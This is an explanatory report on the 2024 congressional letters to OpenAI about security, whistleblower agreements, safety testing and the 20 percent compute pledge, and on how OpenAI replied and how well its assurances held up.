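# The 2024 congressional letters to OpenAI on security and whistleblowing

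## What led members of Congress to write to OpenAI in 2024?

In July and August 2024, members of the US Congress sent three letters to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote on 22 July, Senator Chuck Grassley on 1 August, and Senator Elizabeth Warren with Representative Lori Trahan on 8 August. They asked how OpenAI guarded its models against theft and tested them before release, whether it was giving safety research the computing power it had promised, and whether its contracts stopped staff from warning the authorities.

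Most of what the members of Congress asked about had become public since mid-May 2024, largely through people who worked at OpenAI or had recently left. The events went back to early 2023.

### The 2023 breach

Some OpenAI staff had complained internally about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. That limited the damage a good deal, because the hacker got only hints about how to build a model rather than a model that could be run.

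Executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also told the board of directors, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They did not tell the public because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, because they believed the hacker was a private individual not working for a foreign government and therefore saw no threat to national security. They may well have been right, but the FBI would have been better placed to check.

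News of the hack stayed inside OpenAI for more than a year, until The New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous sources. The article, which ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, also reported that there was little evidence that the AI of the day posed a significant risk to national security. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival company Anthropic, said in it that the theft of her own firm's latest model would probably not do great harm. The alarmed employees were thinking about later models, and about whether OpenAI could keep out China if a lone hacker could get in.

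### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

One of those employees was Leopold Aschenbrenner. He was on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. According to the Times, after the breach he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

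He gave a more detailed account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he first wrote the memo and showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, what he called a major security incident prompted him to send it to a couple of board members. Leadership was very unhappy, he said, and the human resources department gave him an official warning. He recalled someone there telling him that it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

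The two accounts may not concern the same incident. The Times understood Aschenbrenner to be alluding to the early 2023 breach. But Patel described him as an original member of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced three months after the all-hands meeting about the hacker. Aschenbrenner did not name the incident, and a correction to the transcript says only that an earlier link pointed to the wrong one. He may have joined OpenAI before the team's launch, or there may have been a second incident.

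OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cited a report in The Information that the alleged leak was to journalists. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a brainstorming document on safety and security measures with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and that this was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do anything the human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. That timeline was hardly secret, because OpenAI had already published a four-year goal for its alignment work, as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* pointed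 out.

The main disagreement is over whether the memo contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him he was being dismissed rather than warned because he had already received a warning for the memo. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. Goldman (2025) set out both versions in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* but could not settle the matter, and nobody outside the company can without the personnel file. Still, Bourgeois's statement did not address the earlier warning, and a company that disciplines an employee for writing to its own board about security has a problem, whatever its reason for later dismissing that employee.

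### The exit agreements

Aschenbrenner could tell this story because he had refused to sign an exit agreement. He said OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed. His position was easier than that of most people who left OpenAI, because he left just before his first equity would have vested and so was giving up something he had not yet earned.

OpenAI asked departing employees to accept both a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and a non-disparagement agreement. An NDA forbids revealing a company's confidential information, and nearly every technology firm uses one. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with true statements. OpenAI tied employees' signatures to their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. That stake was often most of an employee's pay.

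OpenAI's termination letter told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units, according to Vox documents excerpted by the blogger Hasnain. Gizmodo, citing the same investigation, reported that some people got only a week. Employees could lose all their vested units if they refused. Those who signed were barred for life from criticising OpenAI and could not reveal that the agreement existed. If they later broke the agreement, they also risked losing their equity, according to Vox as quoted by Futurism, and became liable for any damages OpenAI suffered.

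Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing vested equity worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They wrote that the law offered him little help and that OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage.

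That coverage began on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreement. The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and the company was dissolving the team, which it had promised 20 percent of its computing power. Altman apologised on X the next day, in a post that Pixel Envy reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it but should have.

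Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman's signature was on the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and Business Insider noted that Piper had found passages in them giving the company sweeping powers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, but he had signed a termination letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Executives do sign long documents without reading them, so none of this proves that Altman lied. That excuse is weaker for Kwon because the letter he signed was short and clear.

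By 23 May OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, former employees compared the emails they had received. Some emails freed the recipient from particular clauses, while others said only that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement. One person pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal standing of an email unclear. Another had stayed quiet about the release because the old agreement still seemed to forbid mentioning its existence, and had to ask OpenAI for permission. The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed such agreements. By then, five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them.

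One former employee who had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement clause thought it did less to silence people than the headlines suggested. This person had always assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had since received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. In their view, ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet, along with informal pressures such as the fear that a lab would make life harder for one's friends there. This matters for what followed because OpenAI had now given up the non-disparagement clause but kept its confidentiality agreements.

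### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, were from OpenAI. Six of those eleven signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

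The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to share it. Because governments do not yet oversee these companies effectively, insiders are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements keep insiders from speaking to anyone except the company itself. Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish people for certain reports of wrongdoing or danger, known as protected disclosures. For private-sector workers, though, this protection mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

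The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms covering risk-related criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. They wanted companies to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

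OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It already had an anonymous hotline for staff. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories had disclosed almost nothing. The accompanying New York Times story contained one specific complaint, from Kokotajlo, who said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The letter's defenders could answer that the contracts explained the lack of detail, which is plausible but impossible to check from outside.

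### The testing of GPT-4o

On 12 July, the Washington Post reported a more detailed complaint, about the safety testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May. The Sun Journal reprinted the report. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. It later wrote a procedure for these tests, the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use it. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and testers compressed the work into a single week. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before the testing began.

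A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Staff had done dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI also had a fallback plan, agreed in April with the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, to respond to any alarming results by launching an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied cutting corners and promised more time for testing in future.

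OpenAI had also said that more than 70 outside experts helped assess the model's risks. It used their findings to build tests around weaknesses in earlier versions, so their work does not resolve the complaint about the final week.

Nobody quoted by the Post claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the unhappy employees had expected it to pass. They were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered. Some of this nuance was lost when Grassley (2024) told Altman that multiple employees had admitted OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. The word "skirted" comes from the preparedness team member's denial that they had skirted anything.

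### The complaint to the SEC

The day after its GPT-4o story, the Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, had written to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) called the letter a follow-up to a formal complaint filed on behalf of one or more current or former employees. The whistleblowers also gave the letter to Grassley's office, which shared a copy with the Associated Press, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, a story run by ABC News.

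KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists the letter's four objections to OpenAI's contracts:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
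- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, although the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to waive the compensation that Congress created to reward whistleblowers and support them financially.

Kohn asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing an NDA, to fine it for each improper contract, and to require it to tell past and current staff about the violations and about their right to report. He also wanted the company to correct the culture of secrecy that he said the contracts had created.

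The legal basis was SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which appears in the eCFR under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication. The main exception covers certain information about a lawyer's representation of a client. OpenAI was not publicly traded, but Whistleblower Network News reported that the whistleblower rules also apply to privately held companies.

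Altman's main defence, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, is weak against a rule like this because a contract can deter people even if the company never enforces it. The May reforms would not necessarily prevent sanctions either. Kohn cited the SEC's 2015 case against the contractor KBR, which the agency sanctioned even though the firm had agreed to fix its wording. Penalties can be substantial. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reported that a JPMorgan unit had agreed earlier that year to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements with clients. It was unclear whether OpenAI's contracts, which the letter sometimes called "prior NDAs", were still in force, and the SEC would not comment.

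The rule is also narrower than the publicity implied, because it protects only conversations with the SEC about securities violations. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has no securities violation to report, unless perhaps the company has misled its investors about the danger. The rule also does not protect employees who talk to a newspaper.

The letter from the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) went out nine days after the Post's story and cited recent reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. Grassley relied on the SEC letter, the Right to Warn letter and both Post articles. Warren and Trahan drew on the New York Times story of 4 June about Kokotajlo and the other signatories.

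## What did the letters ask, and did OpenAI have to answer?

The five senators who wrote on 22 July asked the most questions. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont and Mark Warner of Virginia are Democrats, and Angus King of Maine is an independent. They gave OpenAI until 13 August to answer, as NM Political Report noted.

The lawmakers asked how OpenAI was handling safety concerns and keeping its public promises. They were also concerned about national security, because OpenAI was working with defence and security agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure, and a weakness at the company might have effects outside it.

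### The five senators' twelve questions

The senators first asked about compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. They asked whether OpenAI still planned to keep its promise to give 20 percent of it to safety research, and if not, what the actual share was. A footnote cited a Fortune article reporting that OpenAI had never fulfilled the promise. The question was a good one because OpenAI could have answered most of it with a single number, although it could have raised that number by defining safety research broadly.

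Two questions covered employee agreements. The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees for publicly raising concerns. Their example was the power to exclude people from tender offers, which are company-arranged sales where holders of equity in a private company can sell it for cash. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so someone excluded from these sales could hold valuable equity with no easy way to sell it. Altman's promise never to take back vested equity did not address this exclusion. The senators asked OpenAI, if it wanted to keep such terms, to explain why and to say what stopped it from using them to discourage whistleblowers.

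The senators asked how employees could raise concerns about safety and cybersecurity, and what happened after they did. OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, so the senators also asked whether it followed these rules itself and who its own channels reported to. The reporting line matters because a hotline is not much use if complaints about an executive go to that executive.

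In question 5, the senators asked what protections OpenAI had, or planned, to stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. In the text that Senator Schatz's office published, they refer to the 2023 breach only by citing the New York Times story about it, in footnotes to this question and to the letter's opening sentence.

The senators came closest in question 4a, where they asked whether employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's cybersecurity practices. A truthful answer would have been yes, given Aschenbrenner's memo to the board. But OpenAI could have stopped at yes, because the senators did not ask what the concerns were or what had happened to the people who raised them.

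Grassley, Warren and Trahan did not mention the breach. So nobody asked OpenAI why it had kept the breach from the public and the FBI for more than a year. In a September 2026 letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), by contrast, OpenAI was asked why it had not disclosed incidents involving its AI agents. The omission in 2024 is odd, since the Times story was less than three weeks old when the five senators wrote. Perhaps they thought the company had already given its reasons to the Times, or perhaps they cared more about preventing the next theft.

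Three questions were about outside testing. The senators asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, and whether the company planned to give such experts a role in its testing and governance, for instance on its safety and security committee. They also asked OpenAI to commit to letting US government agencies test its next foundation model (the large general-purpose model underlying its products) before deployment.

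The senators then asked what misuse OpenAI's teams had seen after its models were released, and how large a risk had to become before the company's monitoring was "highly likely" to catch it. The monitoring question was probably the most technically demanding in the three letters, and a specific answer would have let outsiders check it against later incidents. The senators also asked whether OpenAI would publish assessments of the effects of models it had already released.

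Finally, they asked for documentation of how OpenAI planned to meet the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023. This was the only one of the twelve questions that explicitly requested documents. OpenAI could answer most of the others by describing its policies or making new promises, which was a weakness because the complaint was that it had not kept earlier promises.

Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, objected instead that the requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He wanted to know what OpenAI was doing to become a place that welcomed oversight. His point is fair, but a company can give almost any answer to a question about its culture.

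### Grassley's request for records

Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to OpenAI after the five senators did, but his staff had already been in touch with the company. They spoke with OpenAI's staff on 19 July, three days before the five senators wrote, and again on 29 July. They also requested records. According to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald, a Grassley spokesperson said that the staff had asked for documents about past and current employment agreements and that OpenAI had not yet provided them.

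In his letter of 1 August, Grassley wrote that he was concerned that OpenAI's agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. He had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, and the examples he cited from 2014 and 2017 concerned federal agencies. He gave OpenAI until 15 August to answer three questions:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
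- How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? He wanted all records of each one, including what the employee wished to disclose, to whom, and whether OpenAI allowed it.
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

These are much narrower than the five senators' questions. They are also harder to answer with a statement of values, because anyone can read a contract and see whether it has an exception for talking to the government.

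The second question concerned the whistleblowers' claim that employees needed OpenAI's consent for such disclosures. Records of people asking for permission would suggest that the rule operated in practice, but a lack of records would prove little, since people may have had nothing to report or may have been unwilling to tell their employer that they wanted to talk to the SEC. The records might also have identified the employees who asked, and Grassley did not say how he would protect them.

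An answer of "none" to the third question would also have been ambiguous. The whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC, but the SEC does not have to investigate every complaint.

### Warren and Trahan's follow-up

Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, both Democrats from Massachusetts, wrote to OpenAI on 8 August and set a deadline of 22 August. OpenAI had already replied to the five senators in a letter from Jason Kwon dated 31 July, so Warren and Trahan could question specific assurances the company had given.

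The lawmakers wrote that Altman's public comments on safety did not match reports of what OpenAI did. They wanted to understand "whether federal intervention may be necessary", a phrase that *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (The Verge, 2024) also quoted. They also cited the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, when directors said he had not been consistently candid with them. OpenAI later replaced three of the four directors who had voted to remove him.

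OpenAI had told the five senators that it introduced its anonymous hotline for staff, the Integrity Line, in March 2024. Warren and Trahan asked how the company had told employees about it and how many reports it had received. They also asked how many reports had reached the board, what the outcome of each was, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone involved, formally or informally. A low number of reports could mean that employees had few concerns, or that they were afraid to raise them. But the number that reached the board would have shown whether directors heard about any of them.

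OpenAI had also said that its employee handbook now allowed staff to report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked for every version of the handbook since January 2022, and asked which document governed if the handbook conflicted with an employment, severance or non-disclosure agreement. The second question mattered legally because many employers state that their handbooks are not contracts, so an employee whose handbook permits a disclosure but whose signed agreement forbids it would have reason to worry about the agreement. Warren and Trahan also requested the messages OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July about ending the non-disparagement terms.

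Other questions concerned products that had skipped safety reviews. One was the version of GPT-4 in Bing that Kokotajlo had complained about. After initially denying it, Microsoft had admitted testing this version in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every case in which a product had bypassed its safety protocols and to say when it would allow this in future. They also asked for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto.

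OpenAI had said it was moving towards an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing AI models, early access to its next model. Warren and Trahan asked whether the institute could delay or stop a release. The five senators had asked only for access, which is much less useful if the company can release a model despite problems the testers find.

The last questions were about Altman's personal finances. Warren and Trahan cited press reports that his investments were worth at least $2.8 billion and included a growing number of startups that did business with OpenAI. He controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit. When OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's shares rose 10.5 percent and his stake gained $69 million. He had also invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip developer, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy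 $51 million of its chips.

Warren and Trahan asked for OpenAI's new conflicts policy and a list of any audit committee investigations into Altman's conflicts. They also asked whether anyone had required him to sell holdings or stay out of decisions. They argued that being on both sides of such deals might strengthen his incentive to release products quickly, whatever the risk. The conflict of interest is clear enough, but the link to safety is weaker. Altman's Reddit shares rose because of a content deal, and would have risen however long OpenAI tested its next model.

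### What force the letters had

OpenAI did not have to answer the letters. Individual members of Congress may ask private parties to cooperate voluntarily, but they cannot open official investigations or issue subpoenas, according to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a brief by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify, and the House and Senate have delegated the power to issue one to their committees.

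Grassley signed as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, a post that did not allow him to issue a subpoena. A ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee, and Republicans were in the minority in the Senate in 2024. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) explains that the post comes with staff and funding for inquiries, and Grassley named a member of his committee staff as the contact for OpenAI's questions. In most Senate committees the chair needs the ranking member's consent to issue a subpoena, so a ranking member can often block one but cannot issue one alone. A committee must also stay within its jurisdiction, and an AI company's employment contracts are not an obvious subject for the Budget Committee.

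Being in the majority would not have been enough to compel an answer either. According to Rapallo, even a committee chair's letter is only a request until a subpoena follows. Schatz was a senior member of the Senate Commerce Committee, according to his office's *Schatz Meets With White House Science And Tech Director*, but he and the other four signed without committee titles.

The Justice Department (2017) took an even narrower view of individual members' powers. In an opinion about the executive branch, it argued that members have no constitutional authority to conduct oversight unless Congress delegates it to them. Rapallo objected that the department had ignored a court decision recognising members' right to request information. Both agreed that a member acting alone could not force anyone to answer.

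The deadlines had no legal effect, and OpenAI could have let all three pass without penalty. Some press coverage suggested otherwise. The Post wrote that OpenAI "must detail" how often employees had asked to raise concerns with federal authorities.

If a committee had issued a subpoena, OpenAI would have been legally required to comply unless it had a valid privilege or other legal excuse. When someone wilfully refuses, the full House or Senate can refer them for prosecution for contempt, a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, or ask a court to rule that they must comply. Both routes are slow, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) notes that the executive branch controls any prosecution. Rapallo counted only 23 floor votes for contempt in either chamber between 1980 and 2022.

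Companies often answer voluntary requests. One House committee obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents for a two-year investigation of drug prices without issuing a subpoena. That committee could have issued subpoenas if the companies had refused, which the lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI could not do on their own. They could instead apply pressure through publicity and the possibility of legislation. The Post got Grassley's letter exclusively, and Warren and Trahan gave theirs to The Verge.

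### The risk of a false answer

OpenAI could legally have ignored the letters, but lying in reply might have been a crime. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the government can face up to five years in prison, even if the statement was not under oath.

For Congress, however, the law covers only administrative matters, such as payment claims, and any "investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, consistent with the chamber's rules. Bill McCollum, who managed the bill in the House, said in the Congressional Record (1996) that a committee chairman would ordinarily initiate a "review", and that the term was not meant to include "miscellaneous inquiries by committee or personal staff". Congress did not want people who wrote to their representatives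 to fear prosecution. Wallace (1998), in *Lying to Congress*, likewise concluded that the law does not cover information that someone provides outside an authorised investigation or an administrative filing.

A knowingly false answer to any of the three letters would therefore probably have fallen outside section 1001. A prosecutor might have had the best chance with Grassley's letter because he wrote under a committee title and used committee staff. But even that case looks weak, because a ranking member cannot open an official investigation. The separate crime of obstructing Congress is similarly limited to inquiries by either chamber or its committees. Laws against deceiving investors or consumers might still have applied if OpenAI had made the false claim publicly.

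The risk would have been much greater if a committee had later opened its own investigation. If OpenAI's executives had then knowingly repeated a false answer to the committee's investigators, section 1001 would probably have applied, even in an informal interview.

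## What did OpenAI reply, and how have its assurances held up?

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the five senators on 31 July 2024, nine days after they wrote and well before their deadline. Altman made some of the same points on X on 1 August, the day of Grassley's letter. This account of Kwon's reply draws on press reports and passages a critic quoted, so he may have answered some questions more fully than it shows.

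Kwon told the senators that OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", NDTV reported. He gave more specific assurances about compute, non-disparagement agreements, testing and ways for staff to raise concerns. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, thought Kwon had ignored all the important questions and bragged about loosely related work instead. He cared most about the questions on tender offers, employees' warnings about cybersecurity, and government testing before release. He was right about tender offers but a little harsh about government testing, on which OpenAI did say something useful.

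| What the senators asked | What OpenAI is known to have answered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Will it keep the 20 percent compute pledge? | Yes, and the pledge covers safety work across the company | The share spent so far; Stein-Perlman also called the wording misleading |
| Will it enforce non-disparagement agreements? | No, except mutual ones | How many mutual agreements exist: unknown |
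| Will it drop other penalties, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It has never cancelled vested equity | Any promise about tender offers, according to Stein-Perlman |
| How can staff raise concerns, and who hears them? | Through the Integrity Line, among other channels; staff may also go to government agencies | Who the channels report to: unknown |
| Have staff raised concerns about cybersecurity? | Unknown | An answer, according to Stein-Perlman |
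| How does it prevent the theft of models? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can outside experts test models before release? | More than 100 helped assess GPT-4o | What access they had: unknown |
| Will experts have a role in governance? | A new safety and security committee was reviewing OpenAI's processes | Whether independent experts would join it: unknown |
| Will the government get to test the next model first? | OpenAI was working on an agreement | A firm commitment |
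| Monitoring after release, impact assessments, and documents on the White House commitments | Unknown | Unknown |

### Contracts and equity

Kwon pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except where the agreement was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The exception makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a former executive is staying quiet because of such an agreement. It may cover only a handful of people, though, and a mutual agreement can be a reasonable way to settle a dispute.

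OpenAI's other statements that week left out the exception. The Press Herald reported that a company spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, responded to Grassley's letter by saying OpenAI had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees". Altman's post, as quoted in the same story, didn't mention the exception either. Most people who read only the public statements would have thought the release had no exceptions.

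The senators also asked about tender offers. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and had confirmed to staff in May and July that it would not. As far as anyone knows, this was true, but it did not answer the senators' question.

Stein-Perlman was puzzled that OpenAI had not publicly ruled out excluding critics from equity sales. He doubted that it would exclude them, because doing so would look terrible after Altman's promises about equity, and because the company had said something internally about including former employees. OpenAI therefore had good reason to rule out the practice publicly. Perhaps its lawyers wanted to preserve the option. Former employees with most of their wealth in OpenAI equity still had some reason to be careful about what they said.

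### The 20 percent pledge

The compute pledge was OpenAI's most measurable promise and the one people have most often misdescribed. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the July announcement of the team led by Sutskever and Leike, promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for solving superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI much smarter than humans to follow human intent.

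In the text published by the Office of Senator Schatz, the senators asked about a larger commitment by OpenAI, to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They left out the words "secured to date", which matter a great deal for a company that is buying chips as fast as it can.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI held 100 units of compute in July 2023 and so pledged 20. If it later held 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2 percent, while the promise the senators described would require 200.

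Kwon wrote that OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", spread over several years, and was still keeping that promise. The words "we had secured" are accurate, but only readers who know the original announcement can tell what they exclude, which Kwon could have explained in a sentence. Stein-Perlman called his wording close to the most misleading possible. Altman's post was even less precise, referring only to "at least 20% of the computing resources". NDTV and VentureBeat then reported the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources.

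The timing was vague too. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the Superalignment team's work said nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In the illustration, a company with 1,000 units that owed 5 units a year could meet its obligation with half a percent of its compute. The four years run until July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI still has time to keep the pledge.

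Kwon also wrote that the commitment was always meant for safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". Stein-Perlman at first called this "straightforward gaslighting", because as far as he knew everyone, including people at OpenAI, had thought the compute was for Superalignment. He later corrected himself. Kwon had a point, because OpenAI had promised the compute to a problem rather than a team. It had written in 2023 that the new team was its main research bet but that it expected many teams to contribute.

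His point was not enough to make his case, though. Superintelligence alignment is much narrower than "AI safety", which can include stopping ChatGPT from giving bad medical advice. The 2023 announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making current models safer. If the company now counts that existing work towards its 20 percent, it has made the pledge far easier to keep. Stein-Perlman drew the same distinction in his correction, and still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by denying the team compute.

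The evidence that it did so is fairly strong. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn in May 2024 that it never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is the right comparison because OpenAI chose that smaller base. The team received its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, leadership routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

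Five of Kahn's anonymous sources backed up Leike's public complaint that the team had struggled for compute. They said access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but another source said the problem had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a much lower figure in their April 2026 investigation of Altman for The New Yorker, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to extracts in *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi. Tech Brew gave the same range. One researcher said that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained,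 Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief that it had kept its better hardware for work that made money, which is a narrower objection than denying the 1 to 2 percent figure.

Even these figures do not strictly prove a breach. If OpenAI's compute had grown from 100 units to 250 by early 2024, 2 percent of it would have been 5 units, just enough to meet the pledge if it meant 5 percent a year. But it is hard to believe anyone at the company was working to that schedule. An executive who thought the pledge was on track would not have called it unrealistic, and leaders who meant to use most of the compute in the fourth year would probably not have dissolved the team in the first year. OpenAI could settle the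 matter by publishing how much compute it has used, for what, and as a share of which total. Kwon's answer to the senators, as quoted, included none of this information.

### Outside testing and government access

Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 external experts about the risks of GPT-4o. The company had earlier said more than 70, and the higher figure may just be a later count. Consulting that many experts doesn't rule out a rushed final week of testing, which was the complaint.

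He also pointed to the company's new Safety and Security Committee, which was reviewing its processes and safeguards. The senators had asked whether independent experts would have a role in bodies like this one. VentureBeat reported that the committee's leaders at the time were OpenAI board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. A committee that includes the chief executive is not an independent check on him, though it can still do useful work. The committee outlasted the review, and by January 2026 it was a committee of OpenAI's board that could receive safety concerns from staff.

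OpenAI fulfilled its assurance on government access within a month. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced an agreement giving it access to OpenAI's major new models before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Anthropic signed a similar agreement the same day.

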